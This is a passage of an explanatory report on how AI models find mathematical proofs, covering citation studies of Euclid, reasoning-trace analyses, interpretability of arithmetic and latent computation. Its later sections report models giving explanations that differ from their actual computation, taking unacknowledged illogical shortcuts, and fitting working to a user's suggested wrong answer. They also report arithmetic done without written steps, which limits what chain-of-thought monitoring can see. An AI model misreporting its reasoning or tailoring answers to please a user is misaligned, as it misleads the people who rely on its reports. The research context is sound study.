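| Fable 5.1 | 28 | 403 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 295 | 161 |

In every run, most proofs used Heath's argument. Fable 5.1 cited about as many items per proof as GPT-6 Astra, but used a different argument from Heath's in only 34 proofs (7%), compared with 35% for GPT-6 Astra. A long list of basic materials is therefore a poor guide to whether the argument is new.

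The two reviewers read a random sample of 18 Opus proofs that the judge had placed in the "different path" group and agreed with all 18 labels, though they found four borderline. They didn't check a sample from the much larger granularity group, so the judge may have wrongly placed some "different path" proofs there.

Opus was more likely to depart from Heath's proofs on harder propositions. It took a different path in about 10% of cases where Heath's proof was shortest and 69% where it was longest. Li and colleagues suggest that more complex propositions can be proved in more ways. GPT-6 Astra showed the same trend, while Fable 5.1 departed from Heath too rarely for a reliable comparison.

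### What the similarity scores leave out

The models started each session afresh and had to list every item they used, whereas Heath leaves out much that a reader can supply. Wolfram notes that the standard proof of Proposition 12.18, near the end of the *Elements*, cites only four other propositions and no postulates or common notions. By then a reader hardly needs a reminder that equals added to equals are equal.

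Opus's longer lists limit how high their similarity to Heath's can be. If Opus cites 7.7 items for a proposition and Heath cites 4.1, the similarity can't exceed about 0.53, even if Opus cites everything that Heath does. Two Opus lists of equal length have no such limit. With lists of average length, a similarity of 0.37 would mean that Opus had used about three of Heath's four citations, which is closer agreement than one might assume from the score.

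Conventions differ among people as well. Clark University presents Euclid's original proof of Proposition 5.18 with links to the same three propositions that Heath cites, plus two definitions that he doesn't. The two annotations of this one human proof have a Jaccard similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. This is only one proposition, but the study has no comparison of this kind. Heath is its only human baseline, so nobody knows whether a second mathematician who proved all 465 propositions independently would score much above 0.37 against him. The 0.68 comes from three runs of one model, which is more like asking the same person to write out the proofs three times. Li and colleagues acknowledge that proofs by other mathematicians would give a fuller picture.

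### Attempts to change the style

If the style came only from the wording of the task, different instructions should remove it. Li and colleagues tried four prompt variations with GPT-6 Astra on all 465 propositions. Telling the model to prefer mature, previously proved propositions made almost no difference (0.047 standard deviations). Replacing the original inventory with an external table of theorems raised similarity to Heath by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. Even then, 42% to 48% of citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with about 48% in the main run.

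The experiment with the table also suggests a flaw in the main prompt, whose inventory may have identified theorems from earlier books without stating them. Li and colleagues say that the table "made earlier-book theorem statements accessible". If the original inventory lacked these statements, a model working on Book 10 had to recall the statement of a theorem in Book 6 before it could use it, and might well have used materials stated in the prompt instead. This could explain only a small part of the pattern, since access to the statements changed so little. It also doesn't seem to explain Proposition 5.18, because the three theorems that Heath cites there are from Book 5 too.

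Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people prove theorems partly to save themselves effort later, while a model may treat every permitted item as equally available. Training could also contribute. In slides on AI-written proofs in Lean, Macbeth (2025) points out that developers had trained the systems discussed there only to produce proofs, with no reward for short or good ones. One system left much of the power of Lean's automatic tools unused. The prompt variations could not test whether training contributes, because none of them changed it.

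### Why a style doesn't reveal a search

A citation list describes a finished proof, and Li and colleagues did not analyse what the models wrote before reaching it. As with the brainteaser about Sandy and Sue, different searches can end in the same text. For Proposition 5.18, a model might have tried Definition 5.5 first, or only after trying Heath's route and several others.

The results do make it very unlikely that Opus searched without some guide to which statements were relevant. The propositions on which it took a different path had an average of 413 citable statements. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose eight statements from 413, and a computer that tested a million choices a second would need more than 600 years to test them all. Opus typically took about a minute per proposition, and fewer than 2% of its first proofs contained a confirmed error.

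That guide could be memory, since the *Elements* is almost certainly in the models' training data, along with centuries of commentary. Euclid has gone through more than a thousand printed editions, by Wolfram's count. The models departed from Heath's text, which suggests that they weren't simply reciting it. But a model may still have seen a proof that differs from Heath's, since direct proofs of Proposition 5.18 like Simson's have been in print for more than two hundred years.

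## What models write while they look for a proof

Reasoning traces often include the failed attempts that a finished proof leaves out. A trace can show a plan, an attempted case, a contradiction and a new start. But it can also omit computation that happens inside the network, or include reasons that had no effect on the answer.

Companies rarely release their leading models' traces, so most studies use open models that anyone can run, often small ones. These studies also use problems with a short final answer that a program can mark. Their results apply only indirectly to research proofs such as the unit distance result.

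### Turning a trace into data

Researchers usually cut a trace into units, label each unit by the kind of step it contains, and compare the mix of labels across models or problems. *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from research on mathematics education. It has eleven families of heuristics in Pólya's sense: changing the representation, reinterpreting an object, introducing notation or extra objects, restating the goal, simplifying the problem, splitting it into cases, arguing by contradiction, recalling a related problem or theorem, experimenting with examples, working backward, and checking. Routine calculation, repetition, stray remarks and the final answer have separate labels.

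An invented trace illustrates the scheme. The problem is to find how many chickens and rabbits there are among 120 animals with 328 legs.

1. The model writes *c* + *r* = 120 and 2*c* + 4*r* = 328 (introducing notation).
2. It starts trying 0, 1 and 2 rabbits, then remarks that this will take too long (experimenting, and checking).
3. It eliminates *c* to get 2*r* = 88, so *r* = 44 and *c* = 76 (recalling a mathematical tool).
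4. It states the answer (no heuristic).

The trace's profile is each family's share of the heuristic labels. This trace has four labels from four families, so each family's share is 1/4. A solver who went straight from the equations to the elimination would use only two families, with a share of 1/2 each. To compare profiles, Song and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no family in common. It is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the average of the two profiles, minus the average of their entropies. For the two chicken solutions, that is 1.81 − 1.5 = 0.31.

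The second unit shows a limit of the scheme. Trying rabbit numbers one after another is brute force, but it gets the same label as a well-chosen special case. Profiles also leave out routine calculation and count a unit of ten words the same as one of several hundred. They can therefore show which kinds of move a model states, but not how much of its effort went into brute force.

Assigning the labels takes judgement too. Four of the researchers agreed on labels for 1,598 units from 48 traces. In one unit, a model tested its counting method on a small range, checking that 6 is the only number from 3 to 9 whose greatest common divisor with 28 is 2. The annotators disagreed about whether this was an experiment, a check or a simplification, and finally gave it all three labels. Of the six models considered for automatic labelling, Grok-4.1-Fast did best, with an F1 score of 77% against the human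 labels.

### When the old method stops working

Models often fail when a small change to a familiar problem makes the usual method useless. In the two chessboard problems from earlier, for example, moving one of the missing corners barely changes the wording, but the colouring argument no longer rules out a covering. One explanation is that the model has memorised a method and applies it whether or not it works.

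Song and colleagues tested this explanation on MATH-Perturb, which has 115 competition problems and two variants of each. Both variants stay close to the original wording, but only the hard one needs a different method. If a model repeated its old approach, its traces for the hard variant should look much like those for the original. The table shows how much the profiles changed.

| Model | Accuracy, simple variant | Accuracy, hard variant | Divergence from original, simple | Divergence from original, hard |
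|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 76.0% | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.0% | 71.0% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-RLVR | 94.0% | 76.0% | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 58.3% | 31.3% | 0.152 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 69.6% | 40.9% | 0.197 | 0.231 |

All six models did worse on the hard variants and changed their mix of heuristics more on them than on the simple variants. For the first four models the changes were small, about a fifth of the difference between the two chicken solutions. The gap between hard and simple variants was already present in the first five units of each trace. For Qwen3-8B, the divergence over those units was 0.160 for the simple variants and 0.190 for the hard ones. When Qwen3.5-27B relabelled the traces of four of the models, the hard variants again produced the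 larger change.

This is evidence against the simplest memorisation story, in which a model replays the same solution whatever the problem. It doesn't show that the models switched to a suitable method. The comparison includes failed attempts, and a model that gets stuck may check more and try more examples, which would also change its profile. The families are also broad, so a model that recalls a memorised theorem where it doesn't apply gets the same label as one that recalls the right theorem. Song and colleagues accept that models may still reuse particular heuristics inappropriately.

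### Whether training adds strategies

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might teach a model new strategies, or it might only make the model use some of its existing ones more often. Song and colleagues compared correct traces, those that ended in a correct answer, from four small base models and from the same models after reinforcement learning.

They drew a neighbourhood around the profile of each base-model trace, just large enough to reach the third-nearest profile from the same model. *Coverage* is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one trace from the trained model. *Density* is the average number of neighbourhoods that a trace from the trained model falls into, divided by three. High density with low coverage would mean that the trained model's traces are concentrated in part of the base model's range.

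| Base model | Density after training | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.22 | 87% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.25 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.51 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.53 | 95% |

Coverage would fall short of 100% even if training had changed nothing. Suppose the base model produced a second batch of traces of the same size. A neighbourhood would contain none of them only if the three traces nearest its centre all came from the first batch, which has a probability of about (1/2)³, or 12.5%. Expected coverage is then about 88%, and expected density is 1. By that standard, only Olmo clearly lost part of its range. The other three models covered about as much as before or more, but their traces clustered more heavily where the base model's were already common. Two comparisons between unrelated base models gave much lower figures, with densities of 0.53 and 0.59 and coverage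 of 44% and 35%.

The trained models mostly reused mixes of heuristics that their base models already had. But the method makes new strategies hard to detect. A model that learned an unfamiliar theorem would still get the label for recalling a theorem. The researchers also kept only problems that both the base and trained versions of a model had solved at least once. This excludes problems that became solvable through training, where a new strategy would be most likely to appear. Song and colleagues also cite earlier work in which prolonged training extended what a model could solve.

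In a second experiment, the researchers tried to influence which strategies training would reinforce. One group of models had to write a plan before solving each training problem. Another group also received the list of eleven families and had to choose a heuristic before each major step and explain why it applied. Both groups had the same data and reward, and neither saw the list at test time. Across three models, average accuracy was 1.1 to 7.0 percentage points higher in the second group. The largest gain is partly due to a decline in the first group. Training with heuristics raised that model's accuracy from 46.9% to 49.8%, while training with plans alone lowered it to 42.8%.

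One test problem asks for the probability that three different whole numbers from 1 to 6 can be the sides of a triangle. The model trained only with plans checked all 20 triples, wrongly accepted 2, 3 and 5, and answered 8/20. The model trained with heuristics counted the triples that fail, grouped by their largest number. There are 1, 2, 4 and 6 such triples with largest numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively, so 13 fail and the probability is 7/20. This is only one pair of solutions, but the two models were trained from the same starting point and only one used brute force. A model's tendency to enumerate cases can therefore reflect how developers trained it as well as what it is able to do.

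### Useful repair and repeated retraction

A model that changes direction several times in a trace may be working carefully or may be lost. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) looked for the difference in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, which made 100 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, then scored every line from 0 to 100 for how strongly it retracted or redid earlier work. At the threshold used here, a score of at least 50 counts as a backtrack. Two or more backtracks form a burst if each starts within 500 words of the previous one.

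In one example, the problem was to find the smallest positive whole number whose fourth power, plus one, is divisible by 17². Since 2⁴ + 1 = 17, the model tried numbers of the form 2 + 17*t*. Ignoring multiples of 17², (2 + 17*t*)⁴ + 1 equals 17 + 15 × 17*t*. The model left out the 1, so it had 16 instead of the first 17 and concluded that no value of *t* works. It then recalled Hensel's lemma, a theorem that guarantees a solution in this situation, and inferred that it must have expanded the expression wrongly. Four consecutive lines of this passage scored 60 or more, which makes them a burst.

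The model's final answer was 134, which satisfies the divisibility condition, so the model apparently repaired its slip. The answer was wrong only because 110 also works and is smaller. This burst looks like good mathematical practice, even though the attempt failed.

Across the whole collection, most correct traces also contained backtracks. On the 2024 problems, 77% to 80% of correct traces had at least one at thresholds of 50 to 60, compared with 98% to 99% of wrong ones. The first backtrack tended to come earlier in correct traces, after about 2,500 words rather than 3,500. The wrong traces stood out because the backtracking continued to the end. In the last twentieth of a trace, a line had a 9.5% to 9.9% chance of being a backtrack if the answer was wrong, compared with 1.6% to 1.7% if it was correct.

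Wrong traces also contained more bursts, but their length and the difficulty of the problems may explain some of the difference. On the 2024 problems, wrong traces averaged 4.0 bursts and correct traces 1.2, but wrong traces were much longer, with a median of about 14,900 words against 5,800. That is very roughly one burst per 3,700 words in wrong traces and one per 4,800 in correct ones. On the 2025 problems, the two rates were nearly equal. The pooled figures mix easy and hard problems, and a hard problem can cause both wrong answers and late revision. Wrong traces had more bursts in every other combination of model and problem set that the researchers tried, but models assigned all the labels, with no human standard to check them against.

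Early bursts predicted failure poorly. Rezazadeh and Davoodi built a rule that flags a trace using only the text written so far. On the 2024 problems, accuracy without the rule was 73.2%. Discarding the traces flagged after 2,000 words barely changed it, to 73.5%, and discarding those flagged after 5,000 words lowered it to 68.2%. The rule clearly helped only at 12,000 words, where it raised accuracy to 79.4%, but simply discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words raised it to 80.6%.

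Late checking is normal and is different from late retraction. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) sorted the reasoning steps of seven open models into six types of thinking, using a classification from education. In most traces, checking and judging was almost absent at the start and rose towards the end, where it made up about half of the steps for two Qwen3 models. Applying a known procedure made up 27% to 44% of steps, depending on the model, while creating something new made up less than 1%. The low figure for creating is weak evidence about research mathematics, since many of the problems were simple word problems, such as calculating how much a mechanic earned from repairing tyres.

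These traces record search, since the models try approaches and abandon some of them, but the search within a single trace is small. With a few clusters of retractions in several thousand words, it is much closer in scale to the search of de Groot's chess players, who considered perhaps a hundred positions, than to that of a program that tests millions. Counting retractions misses some of the trial and error, because a model can list many cases without retracting anything, but the length of a trace limits how many cases it can write out.

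### People thinking aloud

The closest human equivalent of a reasoning trace is a recording of someone talking while solving a problem. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) labelled recordings and traces with the same 28 elements, which range from checking a step to assessing one's own abilities. The technology news site The Decoder reported, based on the paper's first version (November 2025), that people use more abstraction and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) than models do. That version included a comparison based on only 30 hand-labelled traces. Abstraction was strongly present in 54% of the human traces and 36% of the models', and self-awareness in 49% of the human traces and 19% of the models'.

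One problem in that version was the mutilated chessboard. A person solved it in 166 tokens with the colouring argument. DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, wrote 7,632 tokens. It listed the squares along the diagonal and gave them alternating colours, although they all have the same colour. It later wrote that the numbers of black and white squares were balanced but that the parity of row plus column was not. These claims contradict each other, because the colours represent that parity. The model correctly answered that no covering exists, but no grader should accept its argument. Both the person and the model may have seen the puzzle before.

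The current version of the study, from November 2026, has 1,346 human recordings and reverses the finding about abstraction. On a scale from 0 to 2, adjusted for length, abstraction averaged 0.79 in models' traces and 0.49 in people's. Models scored higher on 25 of the 28 elements. People scored higher on awareness of the situation (0.62 against 0.51) and slightly higher on self-awareness (0.86 against 0.80). Among correct solutions, people no longer scored higher on self-awareness (0.82 against 0.87 for models). Some of the human self-awareness consisted of remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems."

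This doesn't establish that models think more abstractly. Li, Kargupta and colleagues point out that people leave practised steps unsaid, so a recording may miss abstractions that a model would spell out. The published averages also imply that the models succeeded more often, in about 80% of attempts compared with about 38% for the humans. The problems were general ones, such as how to deal with a friend who is slow to answer messages, and they didn't ask for proofs. A mathematician at work might produce a very different profile.

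The recordings also suggest that a model's failure is harder to notice than a person's. People's words tended to become muddled when they went wrong, and their logical coherence averaged 1.02 in incorrect attempts, compared with 1.81 in correct ones. The gap for models was only 0.18, as their text stayed coherent from line to line even when they were wrong. A lack of checking was a better warning sign, since the share of reasoning that models spent verifying individual steps was 71% lower in incorrect traces than in correct ones.

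Yuxiang Chen and Jun Wang (2026) make a more direct comparison in mathematics. According to their abstract on the website ScienceToStartup, human solutions alternate compactly between analysis and deduction, while DeepSeek-R1 often goes back over intermediate results. This fits the chessboard example. But if the human solutions were written up afterwards, they may be compact because they were edited. R1 is also nearly two years old, so the result may not describe current models.

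### Mathematicians' assessments

Counting labelled moves doesn't show whether a move was mathematically interesting, but expert readers can judge that. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, used such judgements in evaluations of two models from the summer of 2025. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes a model that was unusually good at "grinding out" answers to medium-hard competition problems and caught some, but not all, of its own errors. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that model's progress on problems that need deep background knowledge and precise calculation. The models' developers paid for the evaluations, though Epoch AI kept editorial control. Both descriptions suggest that knowledge and reliable calculation accounted for much of what these models could do.

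Outsiders can't easily check such judgements when the problems are secret. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath, its hardest problem set, private so that models can't train on it. Elliot Glazer, who worked on the set, acknowledged that this makes models' progress harder for the public to interpret. As one remedy, he proposed publishing comments from the mathematicians who wrote the problems on the models' reasoning traces.

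A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows more clearly what grinding can miss. The points (*a*, *b*) with positive whole-number coordinates and *a* + *b* at most *n* + 1 form a triangle with *n* points along each side. Together, exactly *n* lines must cover every point, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle.

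Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* says the key observation for a person is that when *n* is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle has 3*n* − 3 points on its edge, and a line that doesn't run along a side meets at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the *n* lines would cover at most 2*n* edge points, which is fewer than 3*n* − 3 when *n* is greater than 3. Removing the line along the side, with its points, leaves the same problem for *n* − 1 with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces every larger case to *n* = 3, which can be checked by hand and allows 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines.

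No publicly available model solved this problem at the time, though experimental models did. Epoch AI links the difficulty to language models' weak spatial intuition. The proof requires only counting points, so the difficult step was thinking to look at the sides of the triangle.

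## What happens inside the network

A model computes each token of a reasoning trace by passing numbers up through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen to about a hundred. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. Interpretability researchers can record activations, and they can also change some of them to see whether the output changes. Changing them is the stronger test because a network may contain information that it never uses. The most detailed results are about simple arithmetic.

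### A bag of rules for subtraction

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by following a general procedure, like the column subtraction children learn, or by remembering answers. They studied two versions of Llama 3 and two older open models, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

The researchers looked for the components that help produce an answer by replacing one component's activation with its activation on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component was helping if this lowered the probability of the original answer, 158, or raised the probability of the other prompt's answer, 38. In the later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the right answers.

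Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more probable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a second neuron made numbers ending in 8 more probable, and a third did the same for numbers from 140 to 165. Together, the three would single out 158, the only number that all of them make more probable.

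An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Each heuristic is a shallow, narrow rule that couldn't do the subtraction alone. The researchers located the important neurons using only prompts that the models answered correctly, though they also investigated when and why the rules fail. The numbers were small enough to be single tokens (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B), so the finding covers a narrow range of arithmetic.

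### One addition, two accounts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, released by Anthropic in October 2024, adds two numbers. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They then mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and tested the map by changing activations in the original model.

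For 36 + 59, the map shows two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two pathways then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

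This method lets the model add without carrying digits. It works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only one of them can be that close to the estimate.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. That is the method taught in schools, but the map for this longer prompt contained the same two pathways as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add by a separate process. Its explanation can therefore describe a correct way to add 36 and 59 that differs from the method it used.

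The model uses parts of the two pathways in very different settings, which makes them harder to dismiss as shallow than the word "heuristic" suggests. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a list of academic citations, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. This amounts to adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The two pathways still wouldn't work for a pair of ten-digit numbers, because the estimate would have to be accurate to within 5 in several billion.

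Written working can match the computation better than the account of 36 + 59 did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the map showed that it did work out the square root of 64. In another prompt, the user asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have got 4. The model couldn't compute the cosine, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755, with the angle in radians. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to fit it, whereas the square root stayed the same.

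These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small part of the mechanism.

### Unjustified steps in correct answers

Nobody has traced a whole competition solution in this way. For harder problems, researchers instead look in the text for signs that the stated reasoning could not have produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) does this with problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates in North America.

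The researchers chose 215 problems with answers that are hard to guess and kept only the responses with correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then examined the steps for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, in which a model makes an obviously invalid deduction that helps it reach the answer and never acknowledges the flaw. The researchers reviewed the flagged responses by hand. In the table, the second model in each pair writes a long reasoning trace before it answers.

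| Model | Correct answers | Share with a shortcut | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 18.8% | 10.1% to 29.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 114 | 4.4% | 0.9% to 8.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3.7% | 0% to 8.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 1.2% | 0% to 2.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 8.7% | 4.4% to 13.9% |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 115 | 2.4% | 0% to 7.3% |

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that models with long traces take fewer such shortcuts. The evidence is clear only for the two versions of Claude, because the intervals for the DeepSeek models overlap. The Qwen figures are inconsistent. The paper gives Qwen 72B a rate of 8.7%, which fits 10 responses out of 115, and QwQ a rate of 2.4%, which fits 1 out of 41, but it attributes the 115 correct answers to QwQ and the 41 to Qwen 72B. If the mistake is in the rates, QwQ took shortcuts more often than Qwen 72B, which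 would contradict the general finding.

One example comes from the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, found that *n* = 1 works. It then tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed. It correctly answered that no *n* from 2 upward works, but cited a "careful examination of the constraints" that does not appear in the trace.

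The missing argument is short. The other two terms are even, so *b* must be even too, and if *n* is at least 3, *b*ⁿ is divisible by 8. Halving the equation then shows that *a* is even, and the original equation shows that *c* is too. Halving all three numbers therefore gives a smaller solution, and the same reasoning applies to that one. Positive whole numbers can't be halved forever, so there is no solution. A similar argument with 3 instead of 2 deals with *n* = 2.

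The model may have guessed from the pattern or done some computation that it didn't write down, and the text doesn't show which. When the researchers generated new responses to problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% contained one again, so the shortcuts weren't random slips. The strongest models also classified their own shortcuts as illogical when shown them in a new session.

An invalid step may also be part of how the model found its answer, rather than a cover for some other method. A problem from 2015 asks for the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all triples (*a*, *b*, *c*) of whole numbers that can be the sides of a triangle. Claude gave the correct answer, 17/21, but wrote that 2 + 4 + 8 + … = −2, which is false because the sum grows without limit. Summing over all triples, subtracting the terms for those that don't form triangles, and using the same false formula throughout gives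 −1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21, because the two errors cancel. Claude could therefore have found the answer through this faulty calculation, even though it proves nothing as written.

### Whether steps depend on the steps they use

Some steps in a trace also appear to draw on others. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared this apparent structure with a measure of what influenced the model. They collected 1,260 traces from five open models on mathematics, science and debating questions. Language models divided the traces into almost 250,000 steps and drew arrows from each step to the later ones that used it.

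In the previous section's trace about chickens and rabbits, the third step eliminates a variable from the equations in the first step and doesn't use the abandoned trial and error in the second. A reader would draw an arrow from the first step to the third.

To measure how much the first step influenced the third, the researchers recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens at each position in the third step. They then hid the first step from the model and computed the probabilities again. They measured the change at each position with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible tokens, where *p* is a token's probability before the step was hidden and *q* its probability after. If two possible tokens go from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37. If they only shift to 88% and 12%, it is about 0.002. The score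 for a pair of steps is the average of the divergence's logarithm over all positions in the later step.

If the model's computation followed the text, high scores should coincide with the arrows. For QwQ-32B on AIME problems, the scores predicted the arrows better than chance, but not much better than a baseline that links each step to the few steps before it. The measured influence mostly reflected how close together two steps were.

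This doesn't prove that the written argument plays no part in the model's computation. If a model repeats its equations before using them, hiding the first copy changes little, even though the argument still depends on the equations. Lee and colleagues also cite evidence that distance alone adds noise to such measurements. The arrows are imperfect too, since the best annotating model had an F1 score of 0.65 against the human annotators' arrows. Still, the result rules out reading a trace's logical structure as a diagram of cause and effect inside the model.

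The arrows still help readers follow the argument in the text. In the traces of the three reasoning models, about 80% of wrong steps had no path to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 14% led to a wrong answer, and 6% fed into a correct one.

### Calculation with no written steps

Models can also do mathematics without writing out any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems and made them answer immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 99.8% of problems with five to seven nested operations and 98.5% of multiplications of two four-digit numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.7% and 65.7% on the same two tasks. Qwen3-235B, an open model, got 11.0% of the nested problems right.

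Some models did better when meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, came between the question and the answer. This raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 on nested problems from 45.8% to 57.0%. The text was the same for every question, so it contained no hints about the answers, but it gave the network more positions at which to compute.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at those positions. One task is to solve a chain of equations, such as finding 3*y* − 79 when *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler such as a row of dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%.

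The researchers could read the intermediate values in the activations at the dots by applying the model's last stage, which turns activations into token probabilities, to the middle layers. To test whether the model used these values, they took two problems with the same arithmetic but different values of *y*, and copied the activations at the dots from one problem to the other. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases. In 6% of cases it became exactly the answer to the other problem, and most of the other changes only made the answer wrong.

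The values appeared in order from lower layers to higher ones both over the dots and when the model answered immediately. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it, so the written steps tracked the calculation fairly closely in this simple task.

Models can do a quickly growing amount of mathematics without writing it out. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) links such gains to better text prediction and to some changes in network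 design. A short trace from a recent model may therefore leave out a good deal of work.

### Planning and search inside the network

The unwritten work could include search, in which the network tests several approaches and writes down only the one that succeeds. The closest direct evidence comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and it wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line in "habit" instead. In a separate test on 25 poems, they activated a word they had chosen at this point, and 70% of the lines ended in that word.

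This is planning, since the model chose the line's ending first and then composed the line to reach it. It is weaker evidence of search. Two candidates were active at once, but the experiment doesn't show the model trying one, finding a fault and rejecting it. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

In mathematics, internal search is still a conjecture. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning while letting it write its own filler. The training raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts would be right, but hardly raised the chance for a single attempt. They suggest that the network might use the filler to explore several candidate answers at once. They have no direct evidence, and acknowledge that more varied answers across attempts would be enough to explain the pattern.

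The design of these networks limits the kind of search they could do unseen. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it produces a token. Extra dots don't raise this limit, but they allow more work in parallel. A network might therefore compare many short possibilities at once without writing anything. A derivation with hundreds of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the written text, because each new token lets the network start again from the bottom layer with the previous result available.

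### From arithmetic to research proofs

This limit is a reason to expect the trace of a long proof to contain at least part of the work that produced it. But it doesn't show how the model chose each step, which is what distinguishes judgement from trial and error. An experiment on 36 + 59 can't show this either, because addition doesn't require choosing an approach.

The models studied also differ greatly from frontier models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and Llama3-8B is older still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of such models unless the developer gives them access. No published experiment shows whether a frontier model chooses between proof strategies with a large collection of narrow rules, like those for subtraction, or with something more general.

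A proof can be checked without knowing how the model found it. Suppose a model guesses that *n* = 1 is the only answer to the 2024 Putnam problem, then writes out the halving argument and says that this is how it found the answer. That description would be false and would mislead anyone who used it as evidence of how models discover proofs. The proof would still be valid, because *b* has to be even whatever the model did first. In the sum over triangles, by contrast, Claude may have honestly described how it reached 17/21, but a grader should still reject the solution, because 2 + 4 + 8 + … is not −2.

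## Systems that run a search around the model

In some systems, ordinary software runs the search and can log every branch, so nobody has to infer the search from a reasoning trace or a network's activations. The model proposes what to try, and the software, called a harness, runs the attempts, stores the results and chooses what to try next. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a well-documented example, searches over single steps of a proof.

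### A tree of proof steps

In Lean, a person or program usually builds a proof by applying tactics, which are small programs that change the list of goals still to be proved. For example, in a proof that there is always a prime larger than *n*, one tactic can define *p* as the smallest factor, above 1, of *n*! + 1 (one more than the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). Another can split the goal into proving that *p* is prime and proving that *p* is larger than *n*.

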